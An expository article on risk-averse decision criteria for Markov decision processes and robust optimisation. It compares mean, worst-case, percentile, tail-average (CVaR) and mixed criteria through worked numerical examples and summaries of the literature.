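# Risk-Averse Decision Models and Average Return: The Evidence and the Argument for Weighing Both

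## Average, worst case, percentile and tail average: the criteria and a small example

A risk-averse decision model is a method for choosing what to do when results are uncertain and the chooser cares about bad results beyond their effect on the average. Much of the theory comes from finance, where investors want to know how much a portfolio could lose as well as what it earns in a typical year. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of trial-and-error learning methods that treat unknown quantities as random, names process control, resource allocation and clinical decision-making as other uses.

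Some risk-averse models score a plan only by its worst result, by a low percentile of its results, or by the average of the worst few per cent. Plans chosen this way often earn little on average, so several research groups have proposed using a weighted sum of the average and a measure of the bad results instead. Whether this compromise is a good one depends partly on why the average was low, and answering that requires exact definitions.

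### Returns, policies and three plans

Most of the literature works with the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a particular action in a particular state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the small example of a factory machine with four states of wear and two actions in each, replacing parts or doing nothing. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is usually cheap but can turn out very costly as the machine ages.

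A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It may fix one action per state, or it may depend on the whole history and include coin tosses. One run of a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each transition is random, so the return R is a random variable, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to the subject. A criterion has to reduce the distribution of R to one number.

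The criteria can lead to different choices even among three plans with simple return distributions. Plan A returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. Plan B returns 70 or −10 with the same probabilities. Plan C always returns 0. Each plan stands for a policy whose possible returns are already known.

### Five ways to score a plan

The ordinary objective is the expected return, or mean. It is the average of the possible returns x, each weighted by its probability p(x):

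E[R] = Σ p(x) · x

Plan A earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 on average and plan B earns 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 10 = 62, so A is the better choice by that criterion. Critics usually object that a mean of 70 hides the possible loss of 200. According to *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018), variance does not solve this problem because it measures the spread of the whole distribution instead of focusing on the bad outcomes.

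The worst-case criterion, or maximin, goes to the other extreme and selects the policy whose lowest possible return is highest:

max over policies π of min R(π)

The worst-case criterion selects C, whose lowest return is 0, compared with −10 for B and −200 for A. Choosing C over B means giving up 62 on average to avoid a loss of 10. The choice does not depend on how likely the lowest returns are, so C would still win if B lost 10 only once in a million runs. Křetínský and Meggendorfer consider worst-case analysis sensible for problems without probabilities, but typically far too pessimistic for problems with them.

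The percentile criterion tolerates a small probability of failure δ, often 0.05. It selects the policy with the highest level y that the return reaches with probability at least 1 − δ:

max y such that P(R ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

In finance, the level y is called the value at risk (VaR). Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed the criterion for MDPs with uncertain parameters in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, and much of the later work builds on theirs.

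On the three plans it behaves oddly. With δ below 10 per cent, the bad outcomes of A and B are too likely to disregard. The guaranteed levels are −200, −10 and 0, and C wins just as it did in the worst case. With δ above 10 per cent, the bad outcomes fall entirely inside the tolerated failures. The levels become 100, 70 and 0, and A wins. A loss of 200,000 in place of 200 would not change that. Plan B comes second on both sides of the line and never first. (Exactly at 10 per cent the winner depends on which of two common definitions of a quantile one uses: the formula above gives plan A a level of 100, the other gives it −200.)

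So a small change in δ moves the decision-maker from the plan with the lowest mean to the plan with the largest loss. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) object that the percentile criterion ignores both the mean and everything below the chosen percentile.

The tail average answers the second objection. It is the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes, and its full name is conditional value at risk (CVaR). Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, built a method for choosing portfolios around it. When returns vary continuously, the definition is simply the expected return given that the return is no better than the value at risk. With lumpy distributions this goes wrong. Take plan A and q = 0.2. The value at risk is 100, every return is at or below 100, and the simple definition gives back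 the full mean of 70. But the worst fifth of A's outcomes consists of equal parts −200 and 100, and their average is −50. A formula that works for every distribution is

CVaR(q) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / q }

For plan A with q = 0.2, the maximum is at b = 100, and the formula gives the correct value, 100 − 30/0.2 = −50. The extension matters in practice because, as Rockafellar and Uryasev point out in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), models often use finite samples and lists of scenarios, which produce distributions as lumpy as A's.

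At q = 0.1 the tail averages of the three plans are −200, −10 and 0. C is again the best plan, and choosing it again gives up 62 in average return. The tail average equals the mean at q = 1 and approaches the worst case as q goes to 0. In this example it already equals the worst case at q = 0.1, because the worst tenth contains only one outcome.

Grand-Clément gives the standard result that the tail average also equals the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may not multiply any probability by more than 1/q. At q = 0.1 this limit is 10, which is enough to raise the probability of A's bad outcome from 0.1 to 1. At q = 0.2 the limit is 5, so the adversary can raise that probability only to 0.5, and the lowest expected return is again −50.

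The mixed criterion puts the mean back in. With a mean weight w between 0 and 1, it maximises

w · E[R] + (1 − w) · CVaR(q)

The score depends only on the mean at w = 1 and only on the downside at w = 0. With q = 0.1, plan A scores 70w − 200(1 − w), or 270w − 200. Plan B scores 62w − 10(1 − w), or 72w − 10. Plan C scores 0 at every weight. B scores higher than C when w exceeds 10/72, about 0.14, and A scores higher than B only when w exceeds 190/198, about 0.96. Between those two weights the mixed criterion ranks B first, although B does not rank first under the worst-case criterion or any percentile criterion.

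The adversary picture also applies here. Lobo and colleagues prove that adding the mean with weight w limits the adversary in two ways. The adversary must leave every outcome at least a share w of its original probability, and the largest permitted factor falls from 1/q to w + (1 − w)/q. At w = 0.5 and q = 0.1 that factor is 5.5 instead of 10, so the adversary can raise the probability of plan A's bad outcome from 0.1 to at most 0.55. The good outcome then keeps a probability of 0.45, half of what it had, and the score is −65.

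The numbers favour B, but the result is less sensitive to them than it looks. If B kept its bad outcome of −10 and only its good outcome shrank, some weight would still select it until its mean fell below 3.5. The choice of downside measure matters more. Replacing the tail average with a percentile at δ = 0.2 would put A first on both terms of the sum, so no weight below 1 would select B. A tail average with a larger q can select B without any mixing.

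| | Mean | Worst case | Percentile, δ = 0.05 | Percentile, δ = 0.2 | Tail average, q = 0.1 | Mixed, q = 0.1, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 70 | −200 | −200 | 100 | −200 | −65 |
| Plan B | 62 | −10 | −10 | 70 | −10 | 26 |
| Plan C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | A | C | C | A | C | B |

Classical risk-sensitive control uses yet another objective, the exponential criterion, which weighs returns through an exponential function.

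### Bad luck and wrong models

So far the 0.1 has been a known probability, so the only risk has been outcome risk, which is chance variation in results when the model is known. Model uncertainty is ignorance of the true transition probabilities or rewards. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* separates the two with a pair of experiments. The first runs the same policy many times in a single MDP, and the spread of the returns is outcome risk. The second draws several MDPs from a distribution over the models consistent with the data, runs the policy many times in each, and records only the average return for each MDP. The spread of those averages is model uncertainty.

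The three plans can illustrate both outcome risk and model uncertainty. Suppose there are ten equally plausible models of the world, and plan A averages 100 in nine of them and −200 in the tenth. The arithmetic above is unchanged, but repeating the plan has a different effect. Under outcome risk, a person who runs plan A a thousand times will earn about 70 per run. Under model uncertainty, they will either earn about 100 per run or lose about 200, depending on which model is correct, and more runs won't change that. The figure of 70 then reflects what the person knows about the models, and better data could replace it.

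To apply the criteria to model uncertainty, write ρ(π, P) for the expected return of policy π when the transition model is P. Since P is unknown, ρ is itself uncertain, and one can take its mean, minimum, percentile or tail average across models. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, bring these variants together in a single framework in which only the final scoring rule changes. The worst-case variant is the robust MDP, where an imagined adversary picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set U, the collection of models against which the plan has to hold up:

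max over π of min over P in U of ρ(π, P)

ρ already averages over luck, so being cautious about which model is right does not protect against bad luck. If the model is known for certain and plan A has a 10 per cent chance of −200, each plan has only one value of ρ (70, 62 and 0), and every criterion across models, including the worst case, selects A.

A tail average over outcomes does not by itself protect against a poor estimate of the probabilities, as a driving simulation in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) illustrates. A planning program has to find a route to a target from a fixed set of data. The short route crosses three hazardous cells. It beats the long detour in expectation, but about 27 per cent of drives along it end in a crash. One version of the program computes the tail average from a single best estimate of the crash probability. When the data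 contain few observations of the hazard, this version drives unsafely despite its risk-averse objective. A second version keeps a set of plausible models and avoids the short route even before the data contain a crash. Once the crash probability is known, the tail average over outcomes is enough to reject the short route.

Papers use the same names for criteria applied to different kinds of uncertainty. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, apply the percentile to outcomes, as is usual in finance, while Delage and Mannor apply it to models. Brown and colleagues apply the tail average to uncertainty about rewards, where a machine uses a person's demonstrations to infer what that person wants. A result about one setting does not necessarily hold in another.

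### Opposite conventions

From here on, q is the share of worst outcomes in the tail average, and w is the weight on expected return. The papers' notation varies. Lobo and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both use a confidence level α, so their α = 0.95 is q = 0.05 here. Křetínský and Meggendorfer write q as p, and Grand-Clément writes it as λ.

The notation for the weight is even more confusing. In Lobo and colleagues' paper, λ multiplies the tail average, so w = 1 − λ. In Brown and colleagues' paper, published the same year and also co-authored by Petrik, λ multiplies the mean, so w = λ. A value of λ = 0.8 can therefore describe a very cautious plan or one that mostly maximizes the average. As Grand-Clément warns, part of the literature also measures losses instead of returns, which moves the bad tail from the bottom of the distribution to the top. The common name for the mixed criterion,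 "soft-robust", has other uses too. Some authors use it for an adversary who is penalized for departing from the expected model, and others use it for a plain average over several models.

### Where the average return goes

A policy can have a low average return for three reasons, and only the first is a direct reason to change the criterion. First, the criterion itself can cause the loss, as with plan C, which an exact calculation of the worst case still selects. Second, the approximation can cause it. No efficient general method is known for the percentile criterion, so researchers often substitute a robust MDP. Lobo and colleagues report that the uncertainty sets in these substitutes are often very large and make the resulting policies too cautious. Third, the training method can cause it, because a learning program that updates its policy only on its worst runs improves slowly. *Boosting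 CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) discusses this effect under the name "blindness to success".

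## What the mathematics shows about ignoring good outcomes

In the small example, the worst-case criterion selected plan C, whose average return is 62 lower than plan B's. In return, C protects against loss, since B can lose 10 and C cannot lose anything. But a criterion that scores only bad outcomes can also lower the average return while adding no protection, or almost none, and both cases are simple enough to work through by hand.

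### Ties

Suppose plan C always returns 0, while plan D returns 0 in the worst tenth of cases and 50 in the rest, for a mean of 45. Both plans have a worst case of 0, a tail average of 0 at q = 0.1, and a guaranteed level of 0 at δ = 0.05. D is never worse than C and is better by 50 in nine cases out of ten, yet someone who chooses by any of these measures has no reason to prefer D.

Economists would say that D Pareto-dominates C because it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, applied this idea to robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions with the best worst case over an uncertainty set. They showed that classical methods can return dominated solutions, and proposed choosing a solution that has the best possible worst case and that no other solution dominates.

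*Introduction to Robust Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Iancu (2024), gives an example with four numbers, which can be read as the payoffs of four projects. An adversary picks the one project that will pay out. The first payoff can be at most 1. The second and third can add up to at most 6, the third and fourth to at most 5, and the second and fourth to at most 5. Because of the limit on the first project, no plan can guarantee more than 1, and every plan with at least 1 in each project guarantees exactly that. The plans (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3, 2) therefore have the same guarantee. If each project is equally likely to pay out, the first plan has a mean of 1 and the second a mean of 2.25, so choosing the first gives up more than half of the available average without adding any protection.

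The software can affect which of the tied plans is returned. Iancu shows that whenever some of the tied plans are dominated, the undominated ones all lie on the edge of the tied set. The simplex method, which searches the corners of the set of feasible plans, therefore suits these problems better than interior-point methods, which approach a solution through the middle of that set. It is odd for average return to depend on the choice of solver, which has nothing to do with anyone's attitude to risk.

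In linear problems, one extra step avoids dominated plans, meaning those that another plan matches or beats in every scenario and beats in at least one. Among the plans with the best worst case, one picks the plan with the highest return in a single scenario from the interior of the uncertainty set. If another plan dominated the one picked, its advantage would be a linear function of the uncertain quantities, never negative on the set and positive somewhere. Such a function is positive at every interior point, so the other plan would have had a higher return in the scenario used for picking, and the first plan would not have been picked. Because returns are linear in the uncertain quantities, the expected return equals the return in the average scenario. Breaking ties by expected return is therefore enough to avoid dominated plans, provided that the average scenario lies in the interior.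 According to Iancu and Trichakis, the extra step is no more complex than the original problem. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization*, a later preprint, studies the same idea for nonlinear problems.

The practical gain from this varies. Iancu and Trichakis report a "significant potential upside" in portfolio, inventory and project-management problems. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020) report smaller gains in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*. They generated 250 problems in which a firm must decide which of 40 facilities to open before it knows the demand of 20 customers. In 31 per cent of the problems, their approximately undominated plan opened different facilities from the first worst-case plan the solver found. In those problems, the median saving on randomly drawn demand was 0.57 per cent of cost, and the largest was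 2.03 per cent. In the demand scenario where the two plans' costs differed most, the median saving was 1.52 per cent and the largest was 4.51 per cent. A few of the new plans cost slightly more on random demand, which is possible because an undominated plan need not cost less than every other plan in every scenario.

Decisions made in stages need extra care. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a tumour that needs a total radiation dose of between 50 and 60 units, where the doctors learn the exact figure only after the first of two sessions. Each session can deliver between 20 and 40 units, and any excess harms healthy tissue. The worst-case total is 60 whether the first dose is 25 or 35. But if the tumour needs only 50, a first dose of 25 allows a total of exactly 50, while a first dose of 35 forces a total of at least 55. This difference appears only when the second dose can depend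 on what the doctors have learned. The older test for dominated solutions, applied to a plan that fixes both doses in advance, accepts both 25 and 35 as first doses, because such a plan delivers 60 in every scenario.

The same problem arises in Markov decision processes. Grand-Clément constructs an example with two possible models. One policy earns 1 under both, and another earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Both are optimal under the worst-case criterion. He resolves the tie by choosing the policy with the largest sum of returns across the models.

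The argument from ties is hard to reject, because anyone who cares about the average would accept a better one when the worst case stays the same. But the argument is narrow, since Bertsimas and colleagues found multiple worst-case solutions mainly when the problem data were whole numbers, and many problems have only one. Breaking ties also does not require a weighted sum. One can optimise the downside first and use the mean only to choose among the plans that tie.

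### Small moves away from an optimum

If plan C returned a guaranteed 0.01 instead of 0, the worst-case criterion would select it over D rather than treat the two as tied. That choice would improve the worst case by 0.01 and lower the mean by almost 45. Grand-Clément's example has a milder version of this. A third policy earns 0.5 under the first model and 4 under the second, so if the models are equally likely its mean is 2.25, against 1.5 for the better of the two tied policies. The worst-case criterion never selects it. Getting the higher average in such cases means accepting a slightly worse downside, and calculus gives a reason to expect the first small sacrifice in the worst case to bring a comparatively large gain in the average.

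Take a project whose size x the decision-maker can choose. It costs x² and pays 5x with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The mean and the worst outcome are

M(x) = 4x − x²

D(x) = −x²

The tail average also equals D for any q up to 0.2. The downside is best at x = 0, where the project does not exist, and the mean is best at x = 2. Moving from 0 to 0.1 raises the mean by 0.39 and worsens the downside by 0.01. Moving from 2 to 1.9 lowers the mean by 0.01 and improves the downside by 0.39.

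The numbers are lopsided because a smooth curve is flat at its peak. For a small move h away from the best point for the downside,

M(x + h) ≈ M(x) + M′(x)·h

D(x + h) ≈ D(x) + ½D″(x)·h²

For a small step of size h away from the downside optimum, the gain in the mean is proportional to h and the loss in the downside is proportional to h². Halving the step halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. So if the mean has any slope at the downside optimum, a small enough step in the right direction improves the mean much more than it worsens the downside. The same reasoning supports a little caution at the optimum of the mean.

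Maximising the mixed criterion makes such moves automatically. In this example the criterion is w(4x − x²) − (1 − w)x², which simplifies to 4wx − x², so the best size is x = 2w. At w = 0.5 the project has size 1, a mean of 3 and a worst outcome of −1. That is three quarters of the largest possible mean, with a quarter of the worst-case loss at the size that maximises the mean. Increasing the size further, from 1 to 1.1, raises the mean by 0.19 but increases the worst-case loss by 0.21. The slope argument is a case against the two extremes, but it doesn't determine where to stop between them.

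It also needs a smooth peak in the interior of the range, and many problems don't have one. Suppose the project costs x instead of x². The mean is then 3x and the worst outcome is −x. The worst outcome is still best at x = 0, but only because a project cannot have negative size, and the curve is not flat there. Even for small projects, each unit of size raises the mean by 3 and lowers the worst outcome by 1. With weight w on the mean, the mixed criterion is (4w − 1)x, so the best size is zero when w is below 0.25 and the largest possible when w is above 0.25.

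Kinks cause the same problem, and they are common in worst-case criteria. The worst case over several scenarios is the lowest of several curves, and it often peaks where two of them cross. Suppose two equally likely scenarios return 3x and 4 − x. The worst case peaks at x = 1, where both return 3. Raising x by 0.1 from there raises the mean by 0.1 and lowers the worst case by 0.1. A mixed criterion with w below 0.5 would therefore choose the same x as the pure worst-case criterion.

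With only a few plans to choose from, a small change of plan may not be possible. Among plans A, B and C, C scores highest under the mixed criterion until w reaches 0.14. Randomising does not change this. Choosing B with probability p and C otherwise gives a mean of 62p and a tail average of −10p at q = 0.1, so the gain in the mean and the loss in the tail average both grow in proportion to p. The exchange may still be attractive, at 6.2 to 1, but that depends on the particular numbers and is not guaranteed in advance.

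The best formal evidence for the slope argument concerns small moves away from maximizing the mean. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2018), in *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization*, take the expected reward under the observed data and let an adversary shift the distribution, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. They show that a large class of these problems is essentially equivalent to trading off the mean against the variance. A small amount of robustness always lowers the mean on the data at hand, but it lowers the variance by an order of magnitude more. Similarly, in the project example, going from x = 2 to x = 1.9 lowers the mean by 0.01 and the variance from 16 to 14.44.

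Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found that for concave reward functions, a little robustness substantially reduces the variance of the reward on new data as well as on the data at hand. On new data, the effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how much robustness to use, and they report that tuning robustness only by average performance on new data often gives too little of it.

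These theorems do not transfer directly to a tail average, because variance also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. They also do not show how much average return a decision-maker could recover by relaxing a pure worst-case plan. Only the general slope argument addresses that question, and it requires the peak to be smooth.

### Mixing as a change of weights

Another way to see what the mixed criterion does is to ask how much each outcome counts. The adversary behind the tail average, who may multiply no probability by more than 1/q, makes this easy to calculate. Write pᵢ for the probability of outcome i, Rᵢ for its return and ξᵢ for the adversary's weight. Adding the mean gives

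w · E[R] + (1 − w) · CVaR(q) = min over ξ of Σ [w·pᵢ + (1 − w)·ξᵢ] · Rᵢ

The expression in square brackets is a new set of weights, which still add up to 1. Since ξᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ/q, each new weight lies between

w · pᵢ and [w + (1 − w)/q] · pᵢ

Conversely, any set of weights that stays within these limits and adds up to 1 corresponds to some permitted ξ, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Lobo and colleagues use the same two limits in their proof, where the outcomes are possible models of the world.

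With q = 0.1, the adversary puts as much weight as possible on the worst tenth of outcomes and as little as possible on the rest. It multiplies the original probabilities as follows.

| Mean weight w | Outcomes in the worst tenth | All other outcomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

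The ties occur because nine tenths of the outcomes have zero weight at w = 0, as the top row shows, so improving them does not change the score. When w is positive and every scenario has a positive probability, every outcome has some weight, so a plan that dominates another always scores higher.

The table also shows that at w = 0.5, each outcome in the worst tenth counts 11 times as much, relative to its probability, as an outcome outside it, even though 0.5 sounds like an even balance between caution and the average. With a hundred equally likely outcomes, raising one of the good ones by 1,000 adds 10 to the mean and 5 to the mixed score. Raising one of the ten worst by the same amount adds 55 to the mixed score, as long as it remains among the ten worst.

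All of this assumes that the criterion applies to the return of a whole run, or to whole models. Some planning methods instead apply it at every step so that they can work backwards from the last decision. *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) uses such a method and tests it on a portfolio problem. At each step, the method adds that step's cost to the score of everything that follows, then takes a weighted sum of the mean and the tail average of the total. The weights multiply across steps. With q = 0.1 and w = 0.5, two consecutive steps in the worst tenth count for about 30 times their probability, and a run of ten steps that all fall in the better nine tenths counts for about a thousandth of its probability. Over a long horizon, a mean weight that looks substantial at each step can leave consistently good runs with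 almost no influence on the decision.

### Mixing as a smaller uncertainty set

Replacing the tail average with the worst case gives an even simpler identity. Let P be the original distribution over outcomes and Q any other distribution over the same outcomes. Then

w · E_P[R] + (1 − w) · min R = min over Q of E[R] under wP + (1 − w)Q

The adversary does best by putting all of Q on the worst outcome, which gives the left-hand side. Statisticians call the set of distributions wP + (1 − w)Q a contamination set, in which the outcome comes from the trusted distribution P with probability w and otherwise from an arbitrary distribution Q. For plan A at w = 0.5, the score is −65, the same as with the tail average at q = 0.1, because the worst tenth of A's outcomes are all −200.

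A mixture that puts weight w on the mean under a distribution P and the rest on the worst case is itself a worst case over a smaller set of distributions. At w = 0 the set contains every distribution over the outcomes. It shrinks towards P as w rises, and at w = 1 it contains only P. Giving the average some weight can therefore lead to the same formula as keeping the worst-case criterion but replacing the usual uncertainty sets with smaller ones. A defender of worst-case planning can accept the mixture without giving up the principle, and an advocate of the mixture has to explain why P deserves weight w.

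*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves a related result for MDPs. For uncertainty sets shaped like a ball around a best-guess model, a policy's worst-case value equals its value under an objective that subtracts a penalty from the ordinary objective for the best-guess model. The penalty depends on the set, the policy and the policy's value in each state. A worst-case criterion of this kind therefore still takes ordinary performance into account.

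The identity for the mixture concerns weights on complete outcomes or complete models, so it does not imply that shrinking a robust MDP's uncertainty set always gives a weighted sum. If the adversary can contaminate every transition separately, the effect compounds, as it does with Petrik and Subramanian's criterion. At w = 0.9, the chance of getting through 20 steps without interference is only about 12 per cent.

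Lobo and colleagues credit the soft-robust criterion to Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown (2010), whose framework lets the level of protection vary smoothly across the uncertainty set. An older and more widely known way to soften the worst case comes from Bertsimas and Sim (2004). Their paper, *The Price of Robustness*, introduced a budget Γ that caps how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values together. A budget of zero gives no protection, and a large enough budget gives a full worst-case plan. In between, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of in every scenario. The price in the title is the performance a plan gives up for protection. Someone still has to choose the budget, and *Approximating Multiple Robust Optimization Solutions in One Pass via Proximal Point Methods* (2024) describes the choice between ordinary and worst-case performance as one of the main obstacles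 to using robust optimisation in practice.

A portfolio problem by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, which Iancu includes in his slides, shows how much average return an investor can lose by ignoring good outcomes. An investor divides one dollar between cash, which pays 5 per cent a year, and 199 risky assets with average returns of between about 5 and 35 per cent. The assets with higher averages also have wider ranges. The asset with the highest average, 35 per cent, can return anything from a loss of 30 per cent to a gain of 100 per cent. The investor wants to maximise the final value that the portfolio will reach with at least 99.5 per cent probability.

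If the adversary can push every asset to the bottom of its range at once, each risky asset returns less than cash, so the best plan is to hold only cash, which guarantees 1.05. If the adversary's budget allows only the equivalent of about 46 of the 199 assets to hit bottom, the guaranteed value rises to 1.10, and a rounded uncertainty set raises it to 1.12. Both of these sets include the case in which every asset earns its average, so the average return of each of the two portfolios is at least its guaranteed value. The investor's expected profit therefore at least doubles, from 5 per cent to 10 or more, and the chance of missing the guaranteed value is at most 0.5 per cent.

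That last figure assumes that the assets' returns are independent of each other. If they tend to fall together, 46 is no longer a safe budget. If they are independent, the investor who holds only cash lost those 5 percentage points because of the approximation, not the percentile criterion. The goal was a level that holds with 99.5 per cent probability, and using the largest uncertainty set is a valid but very crude way to compute one.

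## Percentile optimisation and its worst-case approximations

The investor who ended up holding only cash had wanted a level that the portfolio would reach with 99.5 per cent probability. The plan instead protected against every risky asset hitting its lowest value at once, which is far less likely than the 0.5 per cent chance of a shortfall that the investor was willing to accept. Researchers who plan with Markov decision processes routinely make the same substitution, solving a worst-case problem because the percentile they want is too hard to compute. Some of the loss in average return that people blame on percentile optimisation therefore comes from the worst-case approximation.

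### A less pessimistic alternative

In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Delage and Mannor (2007) noted that a strategy often performs quite differently from what its designer expected, because the model's parameters come from data, experience or a designer's guess. Planning for the average model ignores this problem, and planning for the worst model assumes that everything uncertain will go wrong. They presented the percentile criterion as a trade-off between the optimistic and pessimistic views.

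Write P̃ for a transition model drawn at random from those that remain plausible given the data. The problem is

max over π and y of y, such that P(ρ(π, P̃) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is again the expected return under one model, so the percentile is taken over models, not over individual runs. Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case and δ = 0.5 gives the median. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, treats maximising a quantile as a theory of rational preference. In her model, a person who always chooses by the worst case maximises the lowest quantile, a person who chooses by the best case maximises the highest, and the quantiles in between represent less extreme attitudes.

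The level y is useful in its own right because a disappointing guarantee gives people a reason to collect more data or try another method before they use a policy, as Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. Delage and Mannor's 2007 paper also proposed an exploration strategy for cases where spending money, time or computing effort can reduce the uncertainty.

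### When the problem is tractable

Percentile optimisation is NP-hard in general. An efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, it is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, if the rewards can have any distribution.

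Delage and Mannor found an important exception, Gaussian reward uncertainty. With known transitions, a policy fixes x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. Its expected return is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the rewards. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, that sum is Gaussian too, and the guaranteed level is

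y = μᵀx − z · √(xᵀΣx)

with z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The visit numbers x have to satisfy only linear constraints. Maximising y is then a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem for which efficient solvers exist.

Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because a return over many steps involves products of uncertain probabilities. Delage and Mannor approximated the expected return across models with a second-order expansion, which adds a correction for the variances and covariances of the transition probabilities to the return under the average model. They then searched for the policy with the highest approximate value. According to the survey, the method's error relative to the best percentile is of order 1/√(δN), where N is the number of observed transitions for the least-tried combination of state and action. Quadrupling N halves the error bound, but the bound stays large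 if even one action has rarely been tried in some state. The approximate value is also non-convex in the policy, although global search methods found useful solutions in practice.

A percentile method can maximise an approximate average because plausible models agree more closely as data accumulate. By Chebyshev's inequality, the return guaranteed with probability 1 − δ is at most σ/√δ below the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the expected return across models. This deviation typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. With plenty of data for every action, a policy that does well on average must also do well at the percentile.

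Exact solutions are possible when there are only a few plausible models. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) used mixed-integer programming, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, and applied it to relief for slow-onset disasters. Steimle et al. (2021) noted in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that exact methods of this type had until then worked only for small MDPs.

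### The factory machines

Delage and Mannor's machine-replacement problem became a standard test. In it, a factory holds many machines that wear out according to the same uncertain model. The problem suits their criterion because luck largely averages out across so many machines, while an error in the model affects all of them.

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity*, give the rewards for a version with ten states. A machine earns 20 per period in the first seven states of wear and nothing in the eighth. It earns 18 during a normal repair and 10 during a long one, and the discount factor is 0.8. A normal repair reduces the reward by only 2, compared with 20 for a period in the worst state. Goyal and Grand-Clément found that the performance of the policy that is best for the estimated transition probabilities deteriorates under even small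 deviations from those estimates.

*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) has a similar experiment with 50 states and Gaussian rewards. The plan based on average rewards never repairs the machine, while the worst-case plan repairs it in state 49, just before the end. A plan that guards against the worst distribution of rewards, rather than the worst rewards, gave a better trade-off over 10,000 simulated runs. Little is at stake in this comparison, because a discount factor of 0.8 shrinks a cost 49 steps away to less than a fifty-thousandth of its size.

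The machine problem also shows that more caution isn't always safer. The optimal policy is to repair the machine once wear reaches a threshold. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes how risk-averse training lowers this threshold. Repairing somewhat earlier helped when the policy received distorted readings of the machine's condition, because it often made the same decision despite the distortion. With very strong risk aversion, the policy repaired so early that the certified lower bound on its performance fell.

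### Testing the later complaints

Later authors have criticised the percentile criterion for ignoring the mean, ignoring whatever lies below the percentile, and being non-convex.

The complaint about the mean is correct for lumpy distributions such as those of plans A, B and C, where the choice depended entirely on whether δ was above or below 10 per cent. It is wrong for Gaussian uncertainty, because the formula for y gives the mean its full weight of 1 and then subtracts 1.645 standard deviations. For a Gaussian distribution, the tail average at q = 0.05 lies about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The percentile criterion at δ = 0.05 is therefore exactly equivalent to a mixed criterion that combines this tail average with the mean and gives the mean a weight w of about 0.20.

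The Gaussian formula also limits how much average return the criterion can cost. Suppose the policy with the best mean has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the policy with the best percentile has mean m* and standard deviation σ*. Since the latter has at least as high a guaranteed level,

m* − 1.645σ* ≥ m − 1.645σ

m − m* ≤ 1.645 · (σ − σ*)

For each unit of average return that the decision-maker gives up, the standard deviation must therefore fall by at least 0.61. Some people will still find that reduction too small, but in this setting optimising the percentile cannot lower average return without also lowering the standard deviation.

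Experiments give the complaint some support. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) repeats the machine-replacement problem with rewards that the planner has to estimate from data. On every measure, a model that considers both expected and worst-case performance did at least as well as both a percentile model and a distributionally robust model. Some of those measures were percentiles. But no method can beat an exact percentile method at the percentile it optimises when both are tested on the distribution it was optimised for. If the percentile model scores worse on a percentile measure, the cause must be imperfect data or testing at a different percentile, so the result is weak evidence about the criterion itself.

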